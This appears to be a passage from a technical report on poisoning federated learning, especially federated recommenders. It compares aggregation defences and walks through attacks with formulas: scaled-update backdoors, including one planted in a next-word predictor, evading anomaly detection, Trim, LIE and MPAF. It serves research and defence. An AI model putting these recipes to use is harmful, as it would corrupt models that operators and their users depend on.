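# Model poisoning in federated learning: attack, detection and recovery, with recommender systems as a test case

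## Federated learning and the ways a client can corrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices or organisations that hold it. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2016. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server. The server combines the changes into a shared global model and sends it back to the clients. The clients are often phones, but hospitals have also used federated learning to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to build fraud detectors.

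The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot directly check whether a contribution came from real data. In model poisoning, a client sends false contributions that change the model every other client receives.

### One training round

Training runs in rounds, often thousands of them, and Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, divide each round into three steps. In round t the server sends the current global model wₜ, a long list of numerical parameters, to the clients or to a sample of them. Each client i computes the gradient of its loss (the model's error on that client's own data) with respect to those parameters, and reports this gradient gₜⁱ as its model update. The server merges the updates with an aggregation rule A and steps in the opposite direction, because the gradient points towards higher loss:

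wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · A(gₜ¹, gₜ², …, gₜⁿ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. A is usually an average that weights each client by the size of its dataset, though the server can use a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as a median. In many systems, a client takes several steps before it reports, and its update is the model it received minus the model it ended with. The server subtracts the update in the equation above, so a client reports a negative number to raise a parameter. Some papers use the opposite sign, and the server adds the update.

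Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, has used this scheme for tasks such as next-word prediction. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the server trained one Japanese language model in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. About 35.5 million devices were available at some point in that time, and 8.5 million of them contributed, a little over twice each on average. Apple has built its own system, which has produced models for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard.

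Google now also trains Gboard models inside secured server hardware. Devices upload encrypted training data, which only programs that Google has listed in a public log can process. A client in this newer system can still upload false data, but it cannot fabricate a gradient because it no longer computes one. Most research on poisoning assumes the older arrangement, in which devices compute the gradients.

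Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reviewed nine industrial platforms for federated learning. They found that all nine offered plain averaging and seven listed no security guarantee against poisoning. Published features may not match what a company runs in production, but they suggest that an operator who uses a platform without changing it will often start with no defence.

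### The same round in a recommender

A recommender system predicts which items a user will want. In the most common federated design, which Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) describe in *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings*, the model consists of two sets of vectors. A user embedding pᵤ represents the taste of user u, an item embedding vᵢ represents item i, and the predicted score is their inner product:

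sᵤᵢ = pᵤ · vᵢ

Each client is a single user. The item embeddings are the global model, which the server shares with every client. The user embedding stays on the device because a server that held it could multiply it by the item embeddings and work out what the user likes.

The round then runs as before. The server sends out the item embeddings. Each device pairs items that its user has interacted with against items that the user has not, and trains on a pairwise ranking loss. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, write it as a sum over such pairs, with i the liked item and j the other one:

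L = −Σ ln σ(sᵤᵢ − sᵤⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the two items score equally, the pair adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, compared with about 0.05 if the liked item scores 3 higher. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so training moves them towards the right order without constraining their absolute level.

Differentiating one term gives the update that the device sends for that pair:

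∂L/∂vᵢ = −c · pᵤ and ∂L/∂vⱼ = c · pᵤ, where c = 1 − σ(sᵤᵢ − sᵤⱼ)

When the server subtracts these gradients, the liked item moves towards the user's taste vector and the other item moves away from it. The moves get smaller as the model learns to rank the liked item above the other. A malicious client, however, can send any vector for any item, whether or not it reflects a real user's taste.

Items outside the user's pairs have a zero gradient, so the device leaves them out of its update. In the Yelp dataset, which has 25,602 items, Yin and colleagues found that genuine users updated a mean of 76 items each over the whole of training. An item that hardly anyone has rated receives few genuine updates, so a handful of malicious clients can supply a large share of the updates the server receives for it.

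Federated recommenders have reached real users, but few deployments have been published. Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Reconstruction*, report a deployment in a mobile keyboard with a population of hundreds of millions of clients. At that size the server seldom draws the same phone twice, and a stored user embedding would go stale between visits. Their method therefore has the phone rebuild its user embedding from local data each time, taking a few gradient steps with the item embeddings fixed. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, ran a much smaller live trial of a film recommender with the pairwise loss, lasting 53 days with 22 participants. Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*, say that research has kept to basic scenarios and that this severely limits deployment. Yin and colleagues tested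 their attack only in simulation, on public datasets such as Yelp and MovieLens.

### What the attacker controls, wants and knows

How much harm a client can do depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions made about the attacker. These assumptions differ between papers, and results from one setting often do not carry over to another.

An attacker can compromise genuine clients or add fake ones that have no genuine data. Either kind of malicious client can follow the training protocol on doctored data, or skip training and send arbitrary values as its update.

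Researchers disagree about what share of clients to assume is malicious. Attack studies have often assumed 20% to 50%, but Chen and colleagues argue for 1% to 10% because taking over devices at scale is expensive. They add that random selection weakens the attacker further. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients in each round, they calculate that the attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. They also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%.

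That last number is less reassuring than it looks because it applies to one given client. With ten malicious clients among the hundred, at least one of them gets into about two rounds out of three. The argument from cost is also incomplete, since it covers compromised devices, and Yin and colleagues contend that fake users are much cheaper. If anyone can join the system, the operator should not rely too heavily on cost to deter attackers.

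An attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack, which many papers call a Byzantine attack, is meant to make the model wrong on as many inputs as possible. A targeted attack is meant to cause one chosen behaviour and leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact, which makes it harder to notice. The standard example is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of white pixels in the corner of an image, and then predicts the class the attacker has chosen. In a recommender, the usual targeted attack promotes one item, the target item, to as many users as possible. Yin and colleagues consider this a greater threat to recommenders than untargeted attacks because the attacker profits directly, for instance by promoting its own film.

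An attacker's knowledge ranges from full to minimal. With full knowledge, the attacker sees every client's data and updates and knows the aggregation rule. With partial knowledge, it sees the global model, the loss function, and the data and updates of its own malicious clients. In a recommender, an attacker with minimal knowledge has only the item embeddings, which the server sends to every participant. Chen and colleagues object that full knowledge is unrealistic, because an attacker who wanted to read the genuine updates before sending its own would have to wait for the slowest client and might miss the round's deadline. Full knowledge is still a sensible assumption for testing a defense, because attacks tend to be stronger when the attacker knows more.

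| Assumption | Cao and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious clients | 20% by default | 0.03% to 0.5%, all fake | 1% to 10% |
| Aim | Untargeted, or a backdoor | Promote one item | Untargeted, or a backdoor |
| Knowledge | Full | Item embeddings only | Own state, plus past updates of other malicious clients |
| Rounds under attack | All | From round 50 of 300 | Those in which the server happens to draw a malicious client |

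This line of work assumes an honest server, meaning one that follows the protocol and that the attacker has not broken into. Defences also tend to assume that the server can read each client's update, which is not always true. Google's older system used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates, so the server cannot identify a suspicious client from its update. Four of the nine industrial platforms in the survey by Chen and colleagues offer secure aggregation.

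### Measuring the damage

The test error rate is the share of clean test inputs that the model gets wrong. A successful untargeted attack raises it, but a well-made backdoor should barely change it, so a server that monitors only this rate will miss the backdoor.

Testers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate. They add the trigger to test inputs from outside the attacker's chosen class and calculate the share that the model assigns to that class. In one experiment on handwritten digits, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, Cao and colleagues measured a rate of 1.00. A model they retrained without those clients scored 0.01. The rate need not fall to exactly zero, because even a clean model sometimes misclassifies a digit.

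For a recommender the measure is the hit ratio. Let U be the set of users who have not interacted with the target item. Then

HR@K = (number of users in U who find the target item in their top K recommendations) / (number of users in U)

An HR@5 of 0.70 means that seven in ten of these users see the item among their first five recommendations. Yin and colleagues targeted the item with the fewest ratings in each dataset. Its HR@5 without an attack was 0.00 throughout, so the attack causes nearly all of any later rise.

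Any of these measures can be misleading if taken only once, at the end of training. Chen and colleagues point out that a backdoor often conflicts with the model's main task, which makes the attack success rate swing from round to round, so they average over the last 10% of rounds. Under their more restrictive assumptions, several attacks that look consistently strong in idealised tests became unstable or visibly harmed the main task.

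### Why the server needs a way to recover

The server operator must limit how much any client can change the model in a single round, mainly through the aggregation rule. The operator must also detect malicious clients from the updates they send and recover a clean model after removing them. Cao and colleagues treat these three tasks as layers of defense because each can fail. An aggregation rule that withstands a few malicious clients may fail against many, and detection takes time.

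Detecting a malicious client takes time because a single unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. Clients' data follow different distributions (the literature calls such data non-IID), so a genuine client with unusual data also sends unusual updates. Reliable detection therefore requires enough updates from the same client, and in a large system these arrive slowly. When Google trained an English model for Gboard on its older system, no device could have taken part more than eight times in the first 5,000 rounds. The model is often already poisoned by the time the server has enough evidence against a client.

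Removing the client then stops further harm but repairs nothing. Applying the update equation over and over gives

w_T = w₀ − η · Σ A(gₜ¹, …, gₜⁿ), summed over all rounds t before T

so the model still contains whatever the false updates contributed in every round they reached.

Restoring an earlier copy of the model is an unreliable remedy because the round in which the attack began is unknown, so it is unclear which copies are clean. In the attack by Yin and colleagues, for example, the fake users do not take part in training until round 50. Restoring a very early copy is safer but discards most of what the genuine clients contributed.

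The server also cannot simply remove the false updates from the sum, because after the first poisoned round the genuine clients computed their gradients on a model that the attack had already altered. Cao and colleagues tried a version of this by starting a fresh model and replaying only the stored updates of the remaining clients. The resulting models did little better than random guessing.

Retraining from scratch without the detected clients works, and researchers judge other recovery methods against it. But the remaining clients must take part in the whole of training again, which is a lot of work for phones. Training the English Gboard model, for example, took more than 8,600 rounds over 85 days. A recovery method therefore has to come close to the retrained model with much less work from the clients. It also has to tolerate detection errors, since a malicious client that the detector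 missed can send false updates again whenever the server requests new ones.

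## Choosing an aggregation rule that limits malicious updates

Aggregation rules differ mainly in how they treat outliers. Suppose ten clients each report one coordinate of the gradient. Eight genuine clients send 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.14, with a mean of 0.10. The other two clients are malicious and each send 5.0.

### Averages, medians and trimmed means

The usual average, weighted by dataset size, is Google's original rule, FedAvg. If client i holds |Dᵢ| of the |D| training examples, then

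A(g¹, …, gⁿ) = Σ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) · gⁱ

With equal weights, the ten values average 1.08, more than ten times the genuine mean. FedAvg takes little computation but assumes that every client is honest. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that one malicious client that knows the genuine updates can stop training by sending the negative of their sum (−0.8 in the example), which makes the average zero. The weights are another weak point, because the server has to trust the dataset sizes that clients report.

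The coordinate-wise median sorts the reported values separately for each coordinate and takes the middle one. With ten values, it takes the midpoint between the fifth and sixth, which is 0.105 here. The result would be the same if the malicious clients sent 5,000 instead of 5.0. The median's breakdown point, the share of malicious clients at which it stops working, is one half.

The trimmed mean removes the k largest and k smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. With k = 2 the result is 0.11, but with k = 1 one malicious value remains and the result is 0.72. The operator has to set k at least as high as the number of malicious clients without knowing that number, and a higher k discards more genuine data.

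Both rules work best when genuine clients send similar values, but non-IID data spread those values out. Suppose the eight genuine values were −0.9, −0.5, −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1, which still have a mean of 0.10. The two malicious clients would now move the median from 0.05 to 0.25, a shift 40 times as large as in the first example.

The median can also discard what only a minority of clients have learned, even when nobody is attacking the model. If three of ten hospitals treat patients with a rare disease, each of the three might report a gradient of −1.0 for some parameter while the other seven report 0.05. The average is about −0.27, which would raise the parameter, but the median is 0.05, so the server lowers it slightly and the model fails to learn about the disease.

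### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates instead of single coordinates. The operator assumes that m of the n clients are malicious. In the version that Yin and colleagues tested, the server gives each update a score, its average distance to its nearest neighbours:

score(i) = mean of ‖gⁱ − gʲ‖ over the n − m − 2 updates gʲ closest to gⁱ

It then adopts the single update with the lowest score. In the example, with m = 2, the rule compares each value with six neighbours. A genuine value of 0.10 scores about 0.02, while a malicious value of 5.0 scores about 4.07 because only one other value lies near it.

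Krum assumes that genuine updates cluster together, and it keeps only one client's update. Multi-Krum discards fewer updates because it repeats the selection several times and combines the ones it picks. Both need the distance between every pair of clients. For the 6,500 devices in one round of the Japanese Gboard model, that would mean about 21 million comparisons of full updates.

### Clipping, clustering and a trusted reference

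Norm clipping keeps every client but limits the length of its update. If the update is longer than a bound ρ, the server shortens it without changing its direction:

g ← g · min(1, ρ / ‖g‖)

With ρ = 0.2, clipping reduces each malicious value from 5.0 to 0.2, and the average of the ten values is 0.12. Clipping requires no assumption about how similar the clients are and little computation, but each additional malicious client can contribute another ρ to the sum.

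The bound should be low enough to limit malicious updates but not so low that it slows training. Published tests on recommenders have used bounds between 1 and 3. *SparseFed* (2021) points out that genuine updates late in training can be far shorter than a fixed bound, because clients often multiply their gradients by a learning rate that falls over time. It therefore lowers the bound on the same schedule as the learning rate.

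FLAME defends against backdoors by clustering updates before clipping them. The server compares the directions of the updates and keeps only the main cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients. It clips the remaining updates to the median length, so the operator does not have to choose a bound, and averages them. It then adds a little random noise to the model to weaken any remaining backdoor. The noise can reduce accuracy, and the clustering can exclude genuine clients with unusual data.

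FLTrust does not rely on a majority of clients. As Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, describe it, the server holds a small clean dataset and trains on it to get an update of its own, g⁰. It then gives each client a trust score for how closely the client's update matches g⁰ in direction. In full, the rule is

sᵢ = max(0, cos(gⁱ, g⁰))

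A = Σ sᵢ · (‖g⁰‖ / ‖gⁱ‖) · gⁱ / Σ sᵢ

The server gives a score of zero to any update that points away from g⁰ and rescales the others to the length of g⁰. If the server's own value in the ten-client example is 0.1, each 5.0 is scaled down to 0.1. The rule depends on the clean dataset being representative, because the server will give little weight to a genuine client whose data contain patterns missing from that dataset.

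### What a robustness guarantee promises

Some of these rules come with mathematical guarantees that either limit how far malicious clients can move the model's parameters or set a minimum for the model's accuracy.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) contains proofs of the first kind for the median and the trimmed mean. Let α be the share of malicious clients, n the number of clients and N the number of training examples that each one holds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error is

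trimmed mean: α/√N + 1/√(nN)

median: α/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N

The first term is the attacker's contribution. Giving each client more data reduces it, because genuine gradients then agree more closely, but adding clients does not. The median has an extra term but needs weaker assumptions about how the gradients vary.

Recommenders do badly on this measure because each user supplies few examples. In a dataset from the games platform Steam, users average about 31 interactions each, which makes the attacker's term about 18 times as large as it would be with 10,000 examples per client. The proofs also assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is false when users have different tastes.

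A rule's error can also grow with the number of parameters. If the rule is off by δ on each of d coordinates, the whole update is off by δ√d, which is 1,000δ for a model with a million parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) confirms that under weak assumptions the error of both rules grows with √d, and that better estimators avoid this growth. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the two rules for small models because they are simple and fast. An item embedding often has only 32 coordinates, so the growth in error matters less for a single item.

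Xie and colleagues give two reasons why such guarantees can fail to protect a model. The guarantees' assumptions often do not hold, and a bounded change in the parameters does not guarantee a small change in the error rate. As an example of the second, suppose a recommender scores a user's fifth-ranked item 2.00 and the sixth 1.98. Raising the sixth item's score by only 0.03 puts it into the top five. If many users have scores this close together, one small change to an item embedding alters all their lists. Classifiers have the same problem with inputs near the boundary between two classes.

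A limit on each round is weaker still, because small steps can add up. Suppose the server averages clipped updates with ρ = 1 and a learning rate of 1, and 1% of the clients are malicious. These clients can move the model by at most 0.01 per round, but if they always push in the same direction, as in the attack designed by Xie and colleagues, they can move it by 10 over 1,000 rounds.

FLCert offers the second kind of guarantee. It trains several global models, each on a subset of the clients, and predicts by majority vote. Suppose 1,000 clients form 20 separate groups of 50, and for some test input 17 models vote for the correct label and three for another. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can switch at most one vote. Six malicious clients could narrow the vote to 11 against 9, and a seventh could force a tie. Therefore, no six clients can change the prediction,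 whatever updates they send. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote labels correctly by a wide enough margin.

Ten malicious clients in ten different groups control half of FLCert's votes, so the accuracy it guarantees falls to zero when only 1% of the clients are malicious. Xie and colleagues consider this a major limitation, since an attacker can easily add fake clients. FLCert also needs 20 models, while other rules need one, and each of the 20 learns from only a twentieth of the clients.

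### Why a recommender is harder to protect

In a recommender, most users have no update to send for most items. If the server counted each missing update as zero and took the median over all users, the result would be zero for almost every item, and the model would hardly learn. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the rule to each item separately:

vⱼ ← vⱼ − η · A({gⱼⁱ : i ∈ Uⱼ})

Here Uⱼ is the set of users who sent an update for item j, and gⱼⁱ is the part of user i's update for that item. The simulated server in Yin and colleagues' experiments works the same way.

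Fake users can then control the result if they are a majority of the users who update that item. Suppose a system has 10,000 users, and an obscure film receives updates from two genuine users, who send 0.1, and five fake users, who send 5.0. The fake users make up only 0.05% of the system, but the median of the seven values is 5.0. A trimmed mean with k = 2 also gives 5.0, because the two lowest values it removes are the genuine ones. Krum selects a fake update too, because the five fake updates are identical and the distance between them is zero.

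In general, suppose d genuine users and f fake users update an item. A rule with breakdown point α loses its protection when f / (d + f) exceeds α, which is the same as

d < f · (1 − α) / α

For the median, α is one half, so the rule fails on every item that has fewer genuine users than fake ones. Most items in a typical catalogue have few users. In the Steam dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that 97% of items had fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of all clients were malicious, those 197 clients would outnumber the genuine users on nearly all of these items.

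They also derive the share of items at risk when popularity follows a power law, p(x) = C · x^(−β), where x is the number of genuine users who interact with an item. At least

1 − (C / (β − 1)) · (f · (1 − α) / α)^(1 − β)

of the items are then exposed. As an illustration, take β = 2 and let the least popular item have one user, which makes C equal to 1. Under the median the share becomes 1 − 1/f, so ten fake users could outvote the genuine ones on 90% of the items.

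To do that, every fake user would have to update every item, which would be easy to notice. But an attacker who wants to promote one item needs a majority only on that item.

Sampling clients at random can also give the attacker a temporary majority. Suppose 50 genuine and 40 fake users update an item, and the server selects each user with a probability of one in ten each round. The fake users will outnumber the genuine ones in about 30% of rounds.

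Genuine users send updates for some items they have never interacted with, because the pairwise loss needs them for comparison. According to Mi and colleagues, many systems also have devices upload updates for other such items, to hide which items the user has interacted with. Both practices add genuine updates for obscure items, so an attacker needs more fake users to gain a majority. Mi and colleagues warn that too many of these extra updates make recommendations worse and overload communication.

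Clipping each user's whole upload does not rely on a majority, but it favours an attacker who concentrates on one item. If a genuine user spreads an update of length 1 evenly over 76 items, the mean for Yelp, each item receives about 0.11. A fake user can put the whole length into the target item, making its update there almost nine times as large as a genuine user's.

FLTrust requires the server to compute a reference update, but the gradient for an item depends on user embeddings, which stay on the devices. The operator would have to find volunteers willing to share their interactions, but those volunteers may never have interacted with an obscure target item, leaving the server with no reference for it.

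### HiCS: clipping twice and updating fewer items

Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems*, designed a defence for this setting called hierarchical gradient clipping with sparsified updating, or HiCS. It limits how far each item can move in a round, however many users push it. In each round the server

1. clips each user's upload to a fixed length ρ, which Yuan and colleagues set to 1.0;
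2. adds the clipped updates to a memory bank, a matrix with one row for each item;
3. takes out the rows with the greatest length, 10% of them in the experiments, and resets those rows to zero;
4. clips the selected rows to their own average length and applies them to the item embeddings.

If r₁, …, r_q are the selected rows, the last step replaces each one with

rⱼ · min(1, r̄ / ‖rⱼ‖), where r̄ = (‖r₁‖ + … + ‖r_q‖) / q

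The other rows stay in the bank and accumulate. While a poisoned row is there, genuine users can add updates that partly cancel it. Yuan and colleagues recognise that this is unreliable for unpopular items, which few genuine users update, so they added the second clipping.

The second clipping works because one long row barely changes the average. In MovieLens-1M, a dataset with 3,706 films, 10% is about 370 rows. If 369 of them have length 0.5 and the attacker's row has length 8, the average is 0.52, and the server shortens the attacker's row to that length. Doubling the number of fake users would hardly change the result.

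Yuan and colleagues tested the parts of HiCS separately against their own attack, using two recommender models on MovieLens-1M and Amazon music purchases. Clipping alone held down the target item's HR@5 with only one of the models, and only when 0.1% of users were malicious. Adding the memory bank protected both models at 0.1%, but HR@5 reached 1.0 at 1%. With both clipping steps, HR@5 stayed at 0.0 even when 10% of users were malicious. In *SparseFed*'s experiments on general federated learning, applying only the largest entries of the aggregated update gave no protection without clipping, so clipping seems indispensable.

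HiCS may not stop other attacks. It limits the length of an item's update, but the attacker can still control the direction, and usually will if most users who update the item are fake. With 0.03% fake users, Yin and colleagues later got the target item into the top five for about 70% of genuine Yelp users despite HiCS. Their attack had 250 rounds, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained for at most about 25 epochs, with the attack starting at the eighth. The longer period may have let many capped updates add up, though the two tests also differed in their models and datasets.

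Another limitation of HiCS is that it protects only the item embeddings. Every user updates the other shared parameters, so Yuan and colleagues expect genuine users to outweigh malicious ones there. HiCS also delays genuine updates, so the model may take longer to learn new and obscure items.

### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

A robust rule has drawbacks in every round, including the great majority in which there may be no attack. These drawbacks are greatest when clients' data differ, as users' tastes do in a recommender system.

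Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy lost under attack with each rule as a percentage of the attack-free score. Dividing each score under attack by the fraction of accuracy that remained gives the approximate attack-free score. To measure accuracy, they hide the last item each user interacted with and rank it against 100 items the user has not interacted with. The table shows the share of users for whom the hidden item ranked in the top five.

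| Rule | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Norm clipping | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Krum | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The calculation assumes that each percentage compares a rule with its own attack-free score, not with that of plain averaging. An odd result on Steam supports this assumption: Zhang and colleagues list the median's score of 0.33 under a mild attack as a 20% improvement. That score is higher than the median's attack-free score of 0.28 but lower than plain averaging's 0.57.

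Krum lost accuracy on all three datasets, as expected, since it uses only one user's update per item in each round. The median lost no accuracy on the two film datasets but lost about half on Steam. Steam items average about 22 interactions, compared with 59 in MovieLens-100K and 270 in MovieLens-1M. With so few users per item, the middle value is probably a poor summary of what they like. The trimmed mean matched plain averaging, perhaps because it removed few or no values when there were no attackers to allow for.

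Two other tests were less favourable, although both included malicious users and so do not isolate the rule's own effect on recommendations. With 0.1% malicious users, Yuan and colleagues found that the median and an item-by-item version of Krum made recommendations worse on both of their datasets. The trimmed mean made them worse only on the Amazon data, and neither norm clipping nor HiCS did any harm. HiCS improved accuracy on the Amazon data, but the gain means little in practice because the hidden items reached the top 20 for only one or two users in a hundred.

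*FedAttack* (2022) reports that, on MovieLens-1M with 5% malicious clients, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all greatly reduced accuracy, in some cases by more than an attack did when the server had no defence. Multi-Krum and norm clipping did not cause such a large loss. The results for the median and the trimmed mean contradict the table, possibly because the servers differed in how they handled items that a client had not touched.

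Across the tests, norm clipping reduces model performance only slightly, while Krum reduces it a lot. Results for the median differ even on the same dataset, so an operator considering it should first use it to train a model on their own data, without any attack, and compare the result with plain averaging.

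## How malicious clients poison a shared model

Four published attacks cover the main ways to get a false update past an aggregation rule. One plants a backdoor, and the other three raise the test error rate. The backdoor attack requires the global model and some of the attacker's own training data. The attack by Fang and colleagues also uses the genuine clients' updates. MPAF and PoisonedFL use only the global models that the server sends to every client it selects, so even a fake client can run them.

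### Backdoors through scaled-up updates

A client that trains on doctored data but otherwise follows the protocol has little effect. The server averages its update with many genuine ones, and later rounds soon erase any remaining effect. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, therefore had the malicious client scale up its update before sending it, a method they call model replacement.

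Suppose the server averages the updates of m clients with equal weights, and the attacker has trained a backdoored model X that it wants to become the next global model. The client sends

g = (m / η) · (wₜ − X)

The server divides the malicious update by m, multiplies it by η and subtracts the result, which takes the model from wₜ to X. The other clients' updates also shift the outcome, but only slightly near the end of training, when they largely cancel out. For example, with 100 clients and a learning rate of 1, an attacker who wants to move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53 sends 100 × (0.50 − 0.53) = −3. Without the factor of 100, the update would move the parameter only to 0.5003.

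An attacker who does not know m or η can raise the scaling factor each round and check how well the backdoor works in the next global model.

To make X, the client trains the current global model on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images into each batch of 64, so that the model learned the backdoor without losing accuracy on its main task. Their model classified green cars, and cars in front of a striped wall, as birds. These triggers occur naturally in images, so nobody has to alter the input. They also trained a next-word predictor to complete chosen sentences with chosen words, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

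The image task used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients. The word task used Reddit posts, with about 80,000 users as clients. In both, one malicious client in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without changing accuracy on the main task. Doctored data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. The image result comes from altered copies of only three photographs per trigger, so it is weaker evidence of how well the backdoor generalises.

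The backdoor faded as genuine clients kept training, though even a weak one in the word predictor lasted for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with rare trigger sentences lasted longer because each client updates only the embeddings of words in its own text, so few genuine updates reach the words of a rare sentence. Obscure items in a recommender have the same weakness because they also receive few genuine updates.

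An attacker with several clients can keep renewing the backdoor. With eight malicious clients among the 80,000, or 0.01%, the backdoor's success rate averaged 50% over 100 rounds. An attacker who only doctored data needed at least 50 times as many clients for a similar effect. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than sending poisoned updates over many rounds.

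Norm clipping stops the basic attack because the scaled update is much longer than the clipping bound. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested an attacker that stays within the bound. The attacker trains its model X to stay close to the current global model, then scales the update up only as far as the bound allows. Clipping no longer changes the update, but the attacker needs many rounds.

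If the server looks for unusual updates in some other way, the attacker can add the server's test to its own training objective. Bagdasaryan and colleagues minimise

L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

L_class is the error on normal and backdoor examples together, and L_ano measures how unusual the resulting model would look to the server. The weight α sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up to avoid notice. The evasion works partly because genuine clients with non-IID data also send unusual models. If the server uses secure aggregation, the attacker can leave out L_ano, since the server cannot see individual updates.

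Krum can even help a backdoor. Krum adopts a single client's update, so if it picks a malicious one, no genuine updates dilute the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their attack became stronger under Krum. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) describes an attack that positions the malicious update relative to the others so that Krum will select it. This raised the attack's success rate under Krum and got more malicious updates into Multi-Krum's selection, while the model remained competitive on its main task.

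### Pushing the aggregate away from its honest value

Untargeted attacks that only doctored the training data had limited success against robust rules. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, made the first attacks on such rules that manipulate the updates directly. They treat each round as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for malicious updates that move the aggregate as far as possible from its honest value:

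maximise ‖A(genuine updates) − A(genuine and malicious updates)‖

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, summarise the solution as a push against the honest direction. If ḡ is the average of the genuine updates that the attacker knows, the malicious clients send

g′ = −γ · sign(ḡ)

where sign(ḡ) replaces each coordinate with +1 or −1. The attacker then searches for a size γ that the aggregation rule will let through. The details depend on the rule, and researchers often call the version for the trimmed mean the Trim attack.

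The trimmed mean is vulnerable even when it removes every malicious value. In the earlier example, the eight genuine clients sent values from 0.06 to 0.14, with a mean of 0.10. Suppose two malicious clients now send values below 0.06. With k = 2, the server removes both, but it also removes the two largest genuine values, 0.12 and 0.14. The remaining six average 0.09. The result is the same whether the malicious clients send 0.05 or −5,000, so they can stay close to the genuine range and attract little attention.

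A shift from 0.10 to 0.09 would slow training only slightly. But with the non-IID values from the same example, which range from −0.9 to 1.1, the six remaining values average −0.18, so the server raises the parameter when the genuine clients' average would have lowered it.

An attacker with the same knowledge can instead use LIE, short for "a little is enough". This attack takes the average of the genuine updates and adds a fraction of their standard deviation to every coordinate, so that the result looks like an ordinary client's update. Another attack starts from the same average and searches for the largest disturbance that the rule will accept. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this second attack much stronger than the one by Fang and colleagues because it also fits the direction of the disturbance to the data.

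All of these attacks need information about genuine clients, which a fake client does not have but may be able to substitute for. Xie and colleagues reconstructed synthetic training data from the first 40 global models and ran the Fang attack on updates computed from it. Under the trimmed mean, the test error rate on handwritten digits was 5.46%, compared with 5.66% when the attacker had access to every genuine update. However, digits are easy to reconstruct, and neither error rate is high. *AMA Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks Towards Federated Learning* (2025) reports an attack that uses only the malicious client's original data, which a fake client would still have to find. The attack does more damage than earlier ones under plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

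### Pulling the model towards a random one

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, designed the first poisoning attack for fake clients. The attacker picks a base model w′ that performs badly, for example one with random parameters, and keeps it for the whole of training. In each round every fake client sends

gₜ = λ · (wₜ − w′)

The server subtracts this, which moves the global model towards w′. The attacker does not know the learning rate or the aggregation rule, so it chooses a very large λ, by default one million.

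Under plain averaging, such a λ does more than pull the model to w′. If a share f of the clients is fake and the genuine updates are small by comparison, one round gives

wₜ₊₁ − w′ ≈ (1 − ηλf) · (wₜ − w′)

The model would land on w′ if ηλf were 1. In Cao and Gong's default test on digits, with 1,000 genuine clients, 100 fake ones and a learning rate of 0.01, this product is about 909. The model overshoots w′ and ends up on the other side, more than 900 times as far from w′ as it started. Even ten fake clients would make the product about 99, which fits their finding that 1% fake clients reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing.

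Robust rules prevent the overshoot, but the model can still drift. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, MPAF lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32 percentage points when the number of fake clients was 10% of the number of genuine ones, and by 49 points at 25%. Two simpler attacks, sending random noise and reversing the global model's last change, lowered it by at most 4 points at 10%. The share of clients the server selected in each round, from 1% to 100%, made little difference.

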